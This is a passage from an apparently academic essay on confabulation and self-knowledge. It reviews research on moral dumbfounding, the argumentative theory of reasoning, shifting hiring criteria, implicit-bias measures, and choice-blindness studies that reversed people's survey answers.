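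In a second study, they interviewed 28 students much as the original researchers had. Twenty-one disapproved, and none of the 19 who heard the counterarguments changed their minds. Fifteen chose the statement that they had no strong reason but just felt the act was wrong. By the usual signs they were dumbfounded, yet all 21 who disapproved then said they could not believe the act would have no bad consequences.

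The students had also dropped reasons that the interviewer had not refuted. Many had said at first that the siblings *could* have come to harm. Someone who condemns a drunk driver for the danger he caused need not change her mind on hearing that he got home safely. Others had said that incest is wrong in itself, and the absence of harm does not refute that. When the researchers pointed out the inconsistency to 17 students, all agreed that they should not have given up their reasons. Most explained that they had felt under pressure, or had thought they were supposed to answer as if no harm had occurred. Royzman and colleagues compare the students' admissions that they had no reasons to false confessions.

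The third study was designed to count the people who really had no reasons. Of 53 students, 36 disapproved of what the siblings did. Weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they believed the act was harmless, and whether breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong only if it harms someone. Fourteen answered yes to both, and only four of these had disapproved. An interviewer then confronted the four with the conflict in their answers. One changed her verdict and another changed her principle. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one of the 53 students dumbfounded.

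Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, developed the point about risk by rewriting the story so that the pair were first cousins and asking 238 people how likely it was that harm could have resulted. The more likely people thought harm was, the more wrong they judged the act, with a correlation of 0.64. In a later experiment, disgust predicted the judgments better than risk did (0.80 against 0.61), whereas Royzman and colleagues had found that beliefs about harm were the better predictor. The results may differ because Royzman and colleagues asked about gagging, nausea and loss of appetite, while Stanley and colleagues asked people how disgusted they felt, and many people call an act disgusting simply because they think it is wrong.

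A correlation also doesn't show whether the belief in harm or the condemnation came first. A student who recoils from incest may condemn the siblings and then conclude that they will regret it. Royzman and colleagues accept that this may happen, but reply that a student who sincerely expects harm has a reason to disapprove, wherever her expectation came from. That is a good answer to the charge that she has no reasons, but it doesn't answer the charge of confabulation. If revulsion produced her judgment and the judgment produced her belief in harm, then "because they'll get hurt" is a false account of why she condemned them, just as the students who disliked a cold teacher were wrong to blame his accent.

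Stanley and colleagues offer some evidence that thinking about harm can influence moral judgment. In their final experiment, people judged more severely when their attention was drawn to harms that could have occurred. So at least some people respond to this reason, though the result does not show that they would have based their judgments on it unprompted.

### How often people admit to having no reason

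The psychologist Cillian McHugh and others repeated the original interview in *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017). Across four scenarios, participants admitted to having no reason in 17% of cases and gave only an unsupported assertion in another 9%. On a computer, 20% of a student sample and 16% of an online sample chose a statement admitting that they had no reason.

McHugh, McGann and colleagues replied to Royzman's group in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020). They point out that Royzman's figure was four in 53 until an interviewer urged the four to reconsider, which was itself a form of social pressure. Even four in 53 may be too low, because only 36 people disapproved and so had a judgment to defend, which would make the rate 11%.

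Their main objection is that agreeing with a reason does not show that one's judgment was based on it. Almost anyone who disapproves of incest will accept a respectable reason that a researcher offers. They therefore discounted a participant only if she had mentioned the reason herself before seeing it on a list, and in a second study only if she also applied it consistently elsewhere. Under these rules, 17% to 19% of people were dumbfounded by the sibling story. The first rule seems fair, but the second is too demanding. Someone may condemn the siblings because of the risk even if she is, inconsistently, unconcerned about the risks of boxing.

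McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the computer task outside the West. After reading counterarguments, participants chose between saying that there was nothing wrong with the act, that it was wrong and they could give a valid reason, or that it was wrong but they couldn't think of one. The table shows how many chose the last answer. For the third group, mostly from the Middle East and North Africa, the researchers replaced the two most offensive stories with milder ones about a broken promise and a family that eats its dead dog.

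| Sample | Siblings | Cannibalism | Pushing a man off a bridge to save five | Heinz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, 42 students | 17% | 31% | 21% | 19% |
| China, 123 students | not asked | 38% | not asked | not asked |
| India, 181 people | 18% | 24% | 26% | 11% |
| Mainly Middle East and North Africa, 253 people | 9% (promise) | 16% (dog) | 19% | 12% |

Haidt and his co-workers included the Heinz dilemma as a case for calm reasoning, but it also dumbfounded some people. In the small Chinese sample, it did so about as often as the story of the siblings. McHugh and colleagues infer that people may lack reasons for any judgment they have learned by habit and rarely discussed, not just for judgments about disgusting taboos.

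The forced choice makes some of these figures doubtful. Of the 42 Chinese students, 28 chose one of the two answers that call Heinz's theft wrong, but only 10 rated it as wrong when asked again right afterwards. Some of the eight who counted as dumbfounded may therefore not have thought the theft was wrong. The Indian figure for the siblings looks more reliable, because 109 people chose an answer calling the act wrong and the same number then rated it as wrong. The participants were also mostly students or graduates, so the results are weak evidence about these countries as a whole.

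Dumbfounding therefore seems real but much less common than Haidt's account suggested. Most people who condemn these acts say they can give a reason.

### What a dumbfounded person gets wrong

The interviewer asked students to *justify* their judgment, which is different from asking what caused it. A student might know that she condemned the siblings because the idea revolted her, yet agree that revulsion does not make something wrong. She would have no justification to offer, but she would still meet the accuracy requirement because she would be right about her motive. The revulsion would not be a defeater either, since she is aware of it.

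A student who cannot justify her moral judgment may still be following a principle. Any fluent English speaker can hear that "a red big bus" is wrong, though few could state the rule for ordering adjectives. Similarly, the student may have learned that families depend on certain boundaries, and apply this without being able to put it into words.

Dumbfounded people are more candid than the shoppers who praised identical stockings, since they admit that they can't give a reason. Any confabulators are more likely to be among the majority who did give reasons. But the experiments weren't designed to test whether those reasons produced the judgments, so they don't show how many people were wrong about their motives.

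### Reasoning as a way to persuade

In *Why Do Humans Reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) offer an explanation of why people would look for reasons at all if they often judge first. Their argumentative theory proposes that reasoning evolved to help people justify themselves, persuade others, and assess others' arguments. The theory predicts that people producing arguments will favour their own side and settle for weak arguments, because a listener will object if something better is needed. It also predicts that people will be more demanding when they assess an argument they disagree with, since otherwise anyone could mislead them.

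Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, tested this by adapting the Lund group's method of swapping people's choices. They gave 237 people five short logic problems online. In a problem of the same form, a library lends novels, among other books, and none of its novels is in French. The only thing that follows for certain about its books is that some of them are not in French. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and wrote an argument for it.

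Participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as someone else's and told her that she had given a different answer. The answer they attributed to her was correct if she had been wrong, and a common mistake if she had been right.

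About half the participants (53%) said afterwards that they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected their own argument, more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%). A second experiment with 174 people produced nearly the same figures: 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

The second experiment also began with a round of quick, intuitive answers. Participants then had to write an argument for their answer and could change the answer, but only 23 of 164 did. Participants changed 17% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Writing an argument evidently did little to help them find their mistakes, but reading the same argument when it was presented as a stranger's apparently helped.

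That interpretation needs some caution. People who had solved the problem were more likely to notice the switch, so those who remained were on average weaker at the task. Some may also have recognised that the answer now attributed to them was correct, without seeing what was wrong with the argument against it. And more than two in five of those who had been right rejected their own sound argument and kept a wrong answer that they hadn't given but thought was theirs. They favoured whichever answer they thought was their own, as well as being critical of other people's.

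Distrust of strangers is probably not the explanation. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe an experiment that attributed equally strong arguments to either highly trusted or highly distrusted sources. The source did not seem to affect how people rated the arguments. Mercier and Sperber think it matters more whether someone already accepts the conclusion. This explains the results well, but it does not establish why reasoning evolved, because people who think they already have the right answer have little incentive to check it, whatever reasoning was originally for.

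### Was accurate self-explanation ever reason's job?

In his commentary on Doris, Mercier concludes that accurate self-explanation was never the function of reason. If so, the shoppers' reasoning was working properly when they gave a plausible justification on request, since the argumentative theory says that is what reasoning is for. This helps Doris, because a reflectivist who ties agency to accurate self-explanation is relying on an ability that serves another purpose and is only sometimes accurate.

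But people can use an ability for things it did not evolve to do. Nobody evolved to read, and most people learn to. Renters in experiments like Morris's can often say correctly how much they care about rent. Persuasion can also reward accuracy. A man who falsely blames traffic for being late will not convince a colleague who drove the same road just behind him. The diner who tipped because of the sunshine faces no such check, since her companion knows no more about the cause than she does. The need to persuade should therefore make people's explanations of their motives accurate where others can check them, but otherwise only plausible.

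Mercier's conclusion may also make the view Doris criticises too easy to refute. It counts most heavily against the claim that reason exists to report the causes of behaviour, which Korsgaard and Moran do not make. They are concerned with a person who asks whether a consideration is a good reason to act. Answering that question requires assessing arguments, and according to the theory, people can do this quite well.

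Reflectivists face the problem that people assess other people's arguments better than their own. Korsgaard's agent scrutinises her own impulses, but in the second experiment people who examined their own answers mostly approved them, whether or not they were right. An agent who reflects alone may know exactly which desire she is considering and still endorse it uncritically, so being right about her motives would not solve the problem. Hearing objections from someone who disagrees might, which fits Doris's view that people exercise agency partly through conversation. A reflectivist can accept that help too, as long as the person who hears the objection then judges it for herself.

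## Hiring criteria fitted to the preferred candidate, and the evidence on implicit bias

People in the logic experiments judged an argument more leniently when they thought it was their own. Someone choosing between job applicants can be similarly lenient by deciding that the job requires whatever her favourite is good at. In 2005 the psychologists Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen reported experiments in which people seemed to do this without realising it. Uhlmann and Cohen suspected that the cause was the applicant's sex, which most people would refuse to give as a reason for hiring someone.

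### Redefining merit for a police chief

Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to assess an applicant for police chief. Some read about a man, Michael, and others about a woman, Michelle. The applicant was described either as streetwise, meaning tough and used to rough neighbourhoods, but with little formal education, or as well educated but lacking experience on the street. Participants judged the applicant and rated how important various qualities were for the job.

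Participants favoured Michael over Michelle, although they saw the two as equally tough and equally well educated when given the same description. They changed their view of the job instead, rating education as more important when Michael had it than when he lacked it. They made no comparable change for Michelle. Participants who adjusted the criteria to suit Michael also tended to think of themselves as more objective. In another experiment, about a professorship in women's studies, people shifted the criteria in the woman's favour.

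A biased person need not be wrong about her motives. A landlord who turns tenants away for their skin colour, and says so, is biased but does not confabulate. But a member of a hiring panel may say "We need someone with a degree" when she would have called for street experience had Michael been the streetwise candidate. Her reason is respectable, and it may even be a good reason to hire him. But it hides from her and everyone else that his sex helped decide what she counted as a qualification, so his sex is a defeater in Doris's sense.

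Uhlmann and Cohen had to infer most of this because their participants rated criteria instead of explaining their choices, and each saw only one applicant. As in the stockings study, the evidence is a difference between groups, so it doesn't show which participants would have changed their criteria for a different candidate, and some of those who valued education presumably already valued it before the study.

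In a further experiment, some participants committed themselves to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's sex, and the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that people needed flexible criteria to reach their choice, and did not just add them afterwards to justify it. If they had first settled on the man and only then looked for a justification, fixing the criteria early should have made their preference harder to justify without removing it. The panel member's remark about the degree may therefore be partly true, because her belief that the job required one helped produce her decision, although she is wrong about where that belief came from.

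The result may also mean that people who had committed themselves still preferred the man but felt unable to defend choosing him. That would fit Mercier and Sperber's view that people reason to justify themselves to others, and would mean commitment restrained the bias without removing it.

### A replication that went the other way

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues (2020), in *Creative destruction in science*, repeated the police-chief experiment with a much larger sample. Their team included Uhlmann, and they added materials from a 2007 study in which he and Cohen had made people feel objective before they judged applicants. The original findings did not replicate, and several were reversed. Male participants slightly preferred the woman, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female participants showed no consistent preference. Overall, the applicant's sex had no effect on the hiring criteria.

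Hardly anyone had expected this. Of 194 researchers who forecast the results, 184 predicted that male participants would discriminate against the woman.

Participants may have learned to recognise such experiments. Tierney and colleagues think this explanation more likely than a change in attitudes over the 15 years since the first study. Those who had taken part in similar studies were more inclined to favour the woman, as were those who strongly rejected sexist beliefs. The participants who favoured her were also men, who are more likely than women to say they fear appearing sexist. A man who guesses what the experiment is about and rates the woman higher to look good knows what he is doing, so he may be insincere but he isn't confabulating.

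As in the original study, participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to set criteria that favoured one candidate, but this time they favoured the woman. Doris could still cite this as some support, since people who bend their standards are wrong about their motives whichever sex they favour. But the finding concerns a subgroup in a study that found no overall shift in the criteria, so it is weak evidence.

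Tierney and colleagues did not retest the commitment experiment, but they did reanalyse a study with a similar design, about how people assess research on child care. Participants assessed two kinds of study, one that assigned children to home or day care at random and one that matched similar children statistically. Those who saw the results first tended to accept the method that supported what they already believed and find fault with the other, while those who had to say beforehand which method was sounder did not. So there is fairly good evidence that committing to a standard early can stop people adjusting it to reach a conclusion, but the evidence that employers adjust their standards to favour men now looks weak.

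### Endorsed values and measured associations

Other experiments have found discrimination against applicants, even though one failed to replicate. In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported sending about 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with typically White names received about 50% more calls than equivalent ones with typically Black names. Presumably few of these employers would have defended choosing people by name, though the researchers did not ask them. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) also cites an experiment in which people choosing candidates for an honour society discriminated by race despite intending to be fair.

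A popular explanation for such gaps is implicit bias, an evaluative or stereotyping tendency that is measured indirectly and may conflict with what the person endorses. On this account, people sincerely value equality but have absorbed associations that affect their behaviour before they can reflect, or when they have no time to. If these associations are also unconscious, Doris could cite implicit bias as a source of a great many defeaters.

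The best-known measure of implicit bias is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and others introduced in 1998. In the race version, a person uses two keys to sort faces and words as quickly as she can. In one stage, she presses one key for White faces and pleasant words, and the other for Black faces and unpleasant words. In another stage, the faces swap keys. If she is quicker when White faces share a key with pleasant words, researchers infer that she associates good things more readily with White people than with Black people.

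The usual score, called D, is the difference between her average response times in the two stages, divided by the standard deviation of her response times across both. Suppose she averages 700 milliseconds when White faces go with pleasant words and 820 when Black faces do, with a standard deviation of 300. Her score is 120 ÷ 300, or 0.4, which researchers conventionally call a moderate preference. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps slow and erratic people from getting large scores merely because their times are longer. Researchers also discard responses that take over ten seconds, exclude people who press the keys too fast to have read the words, and add a time penalty for mistakes.

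The score is still an imperfect measure of association. Forscher and colleagues note that it also reflects how well people switch between tasks and hold back impulses. In a 2020 review, Greenwald and Calvin Lai put the average correlation between two sittings at about .5. People who score well above average one time therefore tend to score only about half as far above it the next. That makes the IAT tolerable for comparing large groups but a poor guide to any one person.

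### Whether the scores predict or cause behaviour

Successive meta-analyses have found weaker and weaker links between IAT scores and behaviour. In 2009 Greenwald and others reported an average correlation of about .27 across all topics and .24 for race. In 2013 Frederick Oswald and others put the figure for race at about .15. In 2019 Benedek Kurdi and others, who analysed more than 200 reports on attitudes between groups, found an average of about .10. Scores account for roughly 6% of the variation in behaviour at a correlation of .24, and 1% at .10.

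A contributor to Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?* concludes that a general measure, such as the race test, does not predict specific acts by individuals. This is not very surprising, because general attitudes often predict particular acts poorly. Knowing someone's view of exercise, for example, barely helps predict whether she will take the stairs this morning. But the sceptical argument is about particular acts, and a panel member's IAT score gives almost no indication of whether race or sex made the difference in her decision today.

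A correlation also doesn't show whether the associations cause the behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing people's scores and seeing whether their behaviour changes too. Forscher and colleagues combined 492 such studies, with 87,418 participants. The studies compared many different procedures, so the team used network meta-analysis, which can compare procedures indirectly. If some studies compare procedure A with B and others compare A with C, the difference between the two results gives an estimate of how B compares with C.

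Many of the procedures shifted scores slightly. Weakening an association directly, for instance by repeatedly showing people examples that contradict it, reduced measured bias by 0.23 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.10. Procedures that made people feel threatened changed behaviour more, by 0.39, but had no clear effect on scores. Forscher and colleagues tested whether changes in scores accounted for changes in behaviour and found no evidence that they did.

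The evidence is too thin to establish that the associations do not drive behaviour, though that is the natural conclusion. Only 63 samples had the data needed for that last analysis. Most studies involved a single session with university students, and fewer than 7% of samples were followed over time. The effect would also probably be hard to detect. If a procedure shifts scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and scores correlate with behaviour at .10, then behaviour should change by only a few hundredths of a standard deviation, even if the whole correlation is causal. An ordinary laboratory experiment could not detect that. The same arithmetic implies that whatever the IAT measures has at most a very small effect on most behaviour, which counts against using implicit bias to explain a great deal of what people do.

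A small effect can still decide individual cases, as ballot order does. But a lottery for ballot order isolates the cause, and nobody assigns people their associations at random. So the IAT gives Doris much weaker evidence of defeaters than the elections do.

### Predicting one's own score

Psychologists long assumed that people could not report these associations, and some researchers still use *implicit* to mean hidden from introspection. *Are questionable research practices considered a successful career strategy?*, which adapts the IAT to scientists' views of misconduct, describes implicit associations as mostly inaccessible to the people who have them. It relies on a definition by Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji, who called them "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience".

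Part of the evidence for this was that people's IAT scores often differ from their questionnaire answers. According to Forscher and colleagues, the correlation between the two ranges from .07 to .70 depending on the topic, and is highest for attitudes to political parties. But a low correlation does not show that people are unaware of their biases. Someone may notice a twinge of discomfort, decide that it doesn't represent what she thinks, and leave it out of her answer.

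In 2014 Adam Hahn and others tested awareness more directly by asking people to predict their scores on five IATs about different social groups before taking them. The predictions closely matched the actual scores, even though answers to ordinary questions about the same groups did not. *Awareness and Calibration* reports a similar result for baked goods, a subject on which people have less reason to hide their attitudes. In that study, the average correlation between each person's predictions and scores was .41, and the median was .59, because a minority who predicted badly pulled the average down.

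Nisbett and Wilson would ask whether an observer could have done as well, a test that the women who judged the crisis counsellor failed on most of their ratings. Nearly everyone knows that people tend to associate men with careers and women with families, so a person could predict her score by assuming that she is typical. Rahmani Azad, Goedderz and Hahn (2022), in *Self-Awareness and Stereotypes*, checked this with five IATs on gender stereotypes. Shared knowledge explained part of people's success, but they predicted their own scores significantly more accurately than other people or the typical pattern would have. Adam Morris and Benedek Kurdi reached a similar conclusion in 2023, after eight experiments with about 8,000 people and a much wider range of topics.

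These correlations show that people can tell on which topics their associations are stronger or weaker, but not that they can tell how strong any of them is. Someone can predict the pattern of her scores exactly even if all of them are far higher than she expects. For example, a man may know that he associates men with police work more than with teaching, without knowing that he makes the police association more strongly than most of his colleagues do.

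Philosophers also disagree about what kind of awareness this is. *A Patchier Picture Still* discusses Jules Holroyd's view that people know their implicit attitudes only by inferring them from their own behaviour, as they might infer a friend's. The essay objects that Hahn's participants made their predictions before the test, so they could not yet have observed their behaviour on it. This isn't decisive, because past behaviour can also support a prediction. I can predict without introspection that I will be out of breath at the top of the stairs, because I remember the last time. Someone who has noticed herself tense up around certain strangers has similar evidence about her associations. The accuracy requirement does not depend on which view is right.

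Other critics doubt that the IAT measures anything distinctively implicit. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* describes research in which IAT scores and questionnaires about race appear to reflect the same underlying attitude. It also notes that people who know what their scores will be can control or fake them. If these critics are right, the test may be a noisy measure of attitudes that people could have reported themselves.

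### Access, attention and candour

If people can predict their scores, the panel member who favours Michael may have been able to notice that she was more comfortable with a man in the job. She may have noticed and kept quiet, which would be a failure of candour and would make her talk about degrees a lie or close to one. Or she may have failed to pay attention, never asking herself the question. Some evidence suggests that attention helps. Rahmani Azad and colleagues found that predicting their scores led people to acknowledge their bias, much as guided recall helped people notice that someone had swapped their photographs. Reflectivists can welcome this result too, and it makes the panel member easier to blame than someone who could not have known.

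But knowing that one has an attitude is different from knowing that it influenced a particular decision. The students in the detergent study remembered the word pairs but did not realise that these had affected their answers. Similarly, the panel member may admit to a slight preference for male police chiefs and sincerely deny that it affected her view of degrees. In 2022 the psychologists Bertram Gawronski, Alison Ledgerwood and Paul Eastwick argued that researchers should stop equating a biased score on an implicit measure with a decision that the person doesn't realise is biased. Given that distinction, the prediction experiments show that people are aware of what influences their scores, but leave open whether they know when it affects their choices. If the panel member doesn't know, sex can still be a defeater for her decision, even though she is aware of her attitude.

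She can at least look for its influence by asking whether she would have cared so much about a degree if Michelle had been the one who had it. She may struggle to answer honestly, since she has to imagine a judgment she never made and already prefers Michael. Writing down the criteria before reading the applications is more dependable, and it requires her only to suspect that she might be biased, not to find out whether she is. If Uhlmann and Cohen's untested result about commitment holds up, she could make the choice her values support without learning what would otherwise have influenced her.

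## Reversed survey answers and what false self-explanations do

People can commit themselves to an opinion they never expressed if someone convinces them that they expressed it. The Lund group that swapped photographs showed this by secretly reversing people's answers to surveys about morals and politics. Many people defended the reversed opinion, and some still held it a week later. The false explanations in these studies may have changed what people went on to think, unlike those in the card trick, which came after the choice and could not affect it.

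### A survey in a park

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles. The others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the state should monitor email to fight crime and terrorism. The trick worked like this:

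1. The survey had two pages on a clipboard. A lightly glued slip of paper on the first page carried the statements that the participant read and rated. Underneath it, the same statements appeared with the opposite meaning.
2. To reach the second page, she folded the first behind the clipboard, where the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and stayed.
3. When she turned back, her ratings were where she had left them, but beside reversed statements. If she had given an 8 to forbidding surveillance, she now found an 8 next to permitting it.
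4. The experimenter asked her to read out three statements, two of them reversed. He checked that he had understood her ("So you do agree that...?") and asked her to explain.

People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed issues, or 47% overall. They usually did so on the spot, assuming they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. The totals also include reversals that people first claimed to have noticed when the experimenter asked afterwards. For the principles, Hall and colleagues give the share of these as 10.6% in their table and 8% in their text. Overall, 69% of participants accepted at least one of their two reversals. This is higher than the share of reversals that went unnoticed because it includes people who caught one and missed the other.

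Most of these people did not seem indifferent. Hall and colleagues left out neutral ratings, which a reversal would not change, and the ratings in the undetected cases averaged 2.8 on one side of the scale and 7.2 on the other. People caught more reversals of their more extreme ratings, but they still missed 31% at the ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral opinions in general caught no more of the reversals than the rest.

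Three raters then read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original ratings, and judged where each speaker stood on the scale. Their judgments correlated closely with the reversed positions (.71). Fifty-three percent of participants argued at least once for the opposite of their original view, clearly enough that all three raters judged it that way. In the pension study, by contrast, most people who missed a change kept describing the fund they had originally chosen. That was harder in the park survey, because participants had just read the reversed statement aloud and confirmed that they agreed with it.

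People can defend a reversed answer with reasons they already accept. Someone who opposes surveillance may still think that preventing terrorism counts in its favour, and she can cite this when told that she supports surveillance. She still knows what she cares about, even though she is wrong about which side she took. Hall and colleagues also see a difficulty for Haidt. The results fit his claim that people find their moral reasons after they judge, but if strong gut feelings had produced the original judgments, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

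Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign so that the voters seemed to side with the rival coalition. Voters detected no more than 22% of the changes, and some changed how they intended to vote. Results elsewhere are mixed. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves, at least briefly, as more open to the other party's candidate, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. People there were less confident about altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change.

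### Whether the false answer lasts

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, looked for later effects within a single session. Forty people chose between pairs of faces, as in the original card trick, and explained six of their choices. For three of the six, the experimenter had swapped the faces. They then chose from all the pairs again, with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93% of the pairs they had explained without a swap, but in only 57% of the swapped pairs. When they had not noticed the swap, the figure was 44%, so in most of those pairs they now chose the face they had first rejected.

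Weak preferences cannot explain the overall gap, because the experimenter chose at random which pairs to swap and the 57% includes the swaps that people noticed. The 44% could still be misleading, since people may have missed swaps mainly where their preferences were weak. A second experiment tested whether people like a face more simply because they have looked at it for longer. Participants held the rejected face for ten seconds, knowing that they had rejected it, and still kept to their first choice 78% of the time. In a comparison group that went through the card trick, participants kept to their first choice for 62% of swapped pairs.

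Johansson and colleagues could not tell whether people changed their preferences because they believed they had made the choice or because they had also explained it. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) separated these two explanations in experiments with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning schools from local to national control. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them, two of which the tablet had moved to the other side of the scale. Half the participants only read out each proposal and said where they stood, while the others also explained why. Participants could correct any answer, and they corrected about half of the altered ones.

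Participants answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later, and again after about a week. The researchers told them about the trick only after that. People who had corrected a false answer hardly changed their views. When people had accepted a false answer, their answer a few minutes later was on the same side of the scale as the false one in 73% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a week, the figures were 41% and 47%. Some of this shift is ordinary wavering, because people also changed sides within the week on 12% and 17% of the answers that the tablet had not altered.

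People who had argued for the false answer shifted further towards it. The table gives the average shift towards accepted false answers on a 100-point scale, estimated from both experiments together.

| What the participant did | A few minutes later | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Read out the false answer | about 20 points | about 10 points |
| Also argued for it | about 30 points | about 20 points |

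This comparison is not quite fair, because people who had to argue corrected roughly ten more false answers in every hundred, so those who still accepted one may have held weaker views to begin with. When Strandberg and colleagues compared the groups on all the altered answers, corrected or not, the difference was not statistically significant. But a rough calculation suggests that arguing had an effect of its own. Suppose people accept 55 of 100 false answers when they only read them out, and 45 when they also argue. Even if the ten extra corrections came from people whose views would not have shifted at all, leaving them out would raise the average shift from 20 points to about 24, not to 30.

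When people accepted a false answer, how long they argued for it made no difference to how far their views moved towards it. But among people who eventually corrected the answer, those who took longer had moved slightly further towards the false position. Strandberg and colleagues had the informal impression that these participants had often begun to defend the false answer before realising that it was not theirs.

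The second experiment gives reflectivists some support. It included three short puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer, and participants who solved more of them also corrected more false answers. Calling oneself politically engaged made no difference. But reflection helped only those who caught the error, and thinking of reasons seems to have strengthened the mistake in those who did not.

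The effect may depend on the subject matter. Strandberg and colleagues report that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swapped faces changed people's preferences in the short term but not a week later.

Strandberg and colleagues favour the psychologist Daryl Bem's idea that people often infer their own attitudes from what they have said and done, much as they would infer someone else's. On this account, the participants reasoned sensibly from false evidence. Each had some memory of her original opinion and a record that contradicted it. If she gave the two equal weight, she would end up halfway between them, which is roughly where participants' opinions were a few minutes later.

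### Living up to a self-description

Bem's participant is trying to find out what she thinks, but people also describe minds to change them. A father who tells his frightened daughter that she is brave about the dentist may be trying to make her brave. If he succeeds, she will sit still in the chair, and his description will have become truer. The philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this mindshaping, the process by which ascribing a mental state to someone leads that person to conform to the ascription. De Bruin explains in *First-person Folk Psychology* that defenders of mindshaping regard everyday talk about other people's minds as mainly a "regulative practice", which brings people into line with shared norms and only secondarily predicts what they will do.

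The same can happen when people describe themselves. Strijbos and de Bruin (2015), in *Self-Interpretation as First-Person Mindshaping*, develop this idea from the work of Victoria McGeer. On McGeer's view, people who say what they believe or want give others grounds to expect certain behaviour from them. Others treat them as authorities on their own minds as long as they live up to those expectations. Their statements therefore work partly as commitments.

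Strijbos and de Bruin imagine a parent who sincerely concludes that time with her children matters more than promotion, but keeps working late. Each time her spouse complains, she thinks it through again and reaches the same conclusion, until the spouse stops listening. She needs to find out what keeps her at the office and take precautions against it. Moran thinks that someone who manages her own attitudes from outside in this way is still passive towards them. Strijbos and de Bruin reply that whether she is passive depends on why she manages them. A person who goes jogging to clear her head, because she has good reason to want a clear head, is taking responsibility for her state of mind.

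Strijbos and de Bruin then change the stockings example so that the pairs differ. A shopper picks the pair on the far right because of its position but says that she likes the knit, though she had never thought about knits before. From then on she buys only that knit and recommends it to her friends. They think she has earned authority over the claim that she prefers that knit, because she has made the claim true.

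They are right about the preference, but the shopper made two claims. "I prefer this knit" describes an attitude, which she can acquire by living up to the description. "I chose this pair because of the knit" describes a cause, and nothing she buys later can change why she chose that pair. The split-brain patient who said he was going to get a Coke was in the same position. Mindshaping can therefore make true much of what people say about who they are, but not what they say about why they acted, and the accuracy requirement applies to both.

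Velleman's theory is close to McGeer's. Velleman thinks the shopper's wish to make sense of herself would lead her to buy the knit she believes she likes. McGeer puts more weight on other people, who will be puzzled or annoyed if she buys something else. On either account, her remark about the knit can guide her next purchase but not the one she was explaining. For McGeer, the remark is also a commitment that others can hold her to.

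Strandberg and colleagues' results fit either view. People who gave reasons for a false answer had made it more intelligible to themselves, as Velleman would stress, and had also committed themselves to it in front of someone. Strandberg and colleagues mention public commitment as a possible explanation but did not test it.

### Attitudes that someone else planted

The same results show that conforming to an attitude is not enough to make it a person's own. Take a participant who opposed national control of schools, accepted a false record that she favoured it, argued for it, and still favours it a week later. Like the shopper, she mistakenly ascribed an attitude to herself and has conformed to it since. If that made the attitude hers, the researchers would have given her a conviction by moving a mark on a screen, and could as easily have given her neighbour the opposite one.

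McGeer could object that answering a questionnaire is not living up to an attitude. Nobody checked whether this participant voted differently or defended her new opinion to other people, and in more than half of cases people had returned to their original side within the week. Perhaps their other convictions or their friends drew them back. This is a fair criticism of the evidence, but the problem remains. Strandberg and colleagues expect that further arguments for the new position would strengthen it, so a participant who received them, and whose friends happened to share her new opinion, might live up to it for years.

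Some of what looks like mindshaping may also be ordinary misremembering. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a short film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. The researchers secretly changed some of the answers, discussed them with the participants, and then gave them a second questionnaire. Participants who had accepted a false answer often moved towards it in the second questionnaire. People can't make a claim about a filmed kidnapping true by living up to it, so these participants had presumably come to misremember the film. The participants in the political studies may have misremembered their opinions in much the same way.

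The shopper and the survey participant seem to differ in how they would react to learning the truth. The shopper could learn that she first picked the stockings for their position and still go on buying them, because she can see and feel what she likes about the knit. The survey participant might be glad to have discovered the case for national control, or she might want her old opinion back. The new opinion seems to be hers only if she would keep it. Its accidental origin does not count against it, since people pick up lasting tastes from flatmates and chance encounters. The researchers ran the last survey before they revealed the trick, so it cannot show how many participants would have kept their new views.

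Like Doris's test for a defeater, this condition depends on what a person would accept if she knew the cause. It is weaker than the accuracy requirement because she need not actually know where her attitude came from. But unlike conformity alone, it makes the truth about her history matter.

### Epistemic innocence

A false explanation might also help someone to know more than she would have known without it. The philosophers Lisa Bortolotti and Ema Sullivan-Bissett call a faulty belief or explanation *epistemically innocent* if it significantly helps a person to gain, keep or use knowledge, and no better alternative could have given her that benefit at the time. The explanation is still false or badly supported, but it is excusable, much as breaking a window is excusable when a house is on fire and the door is locked.

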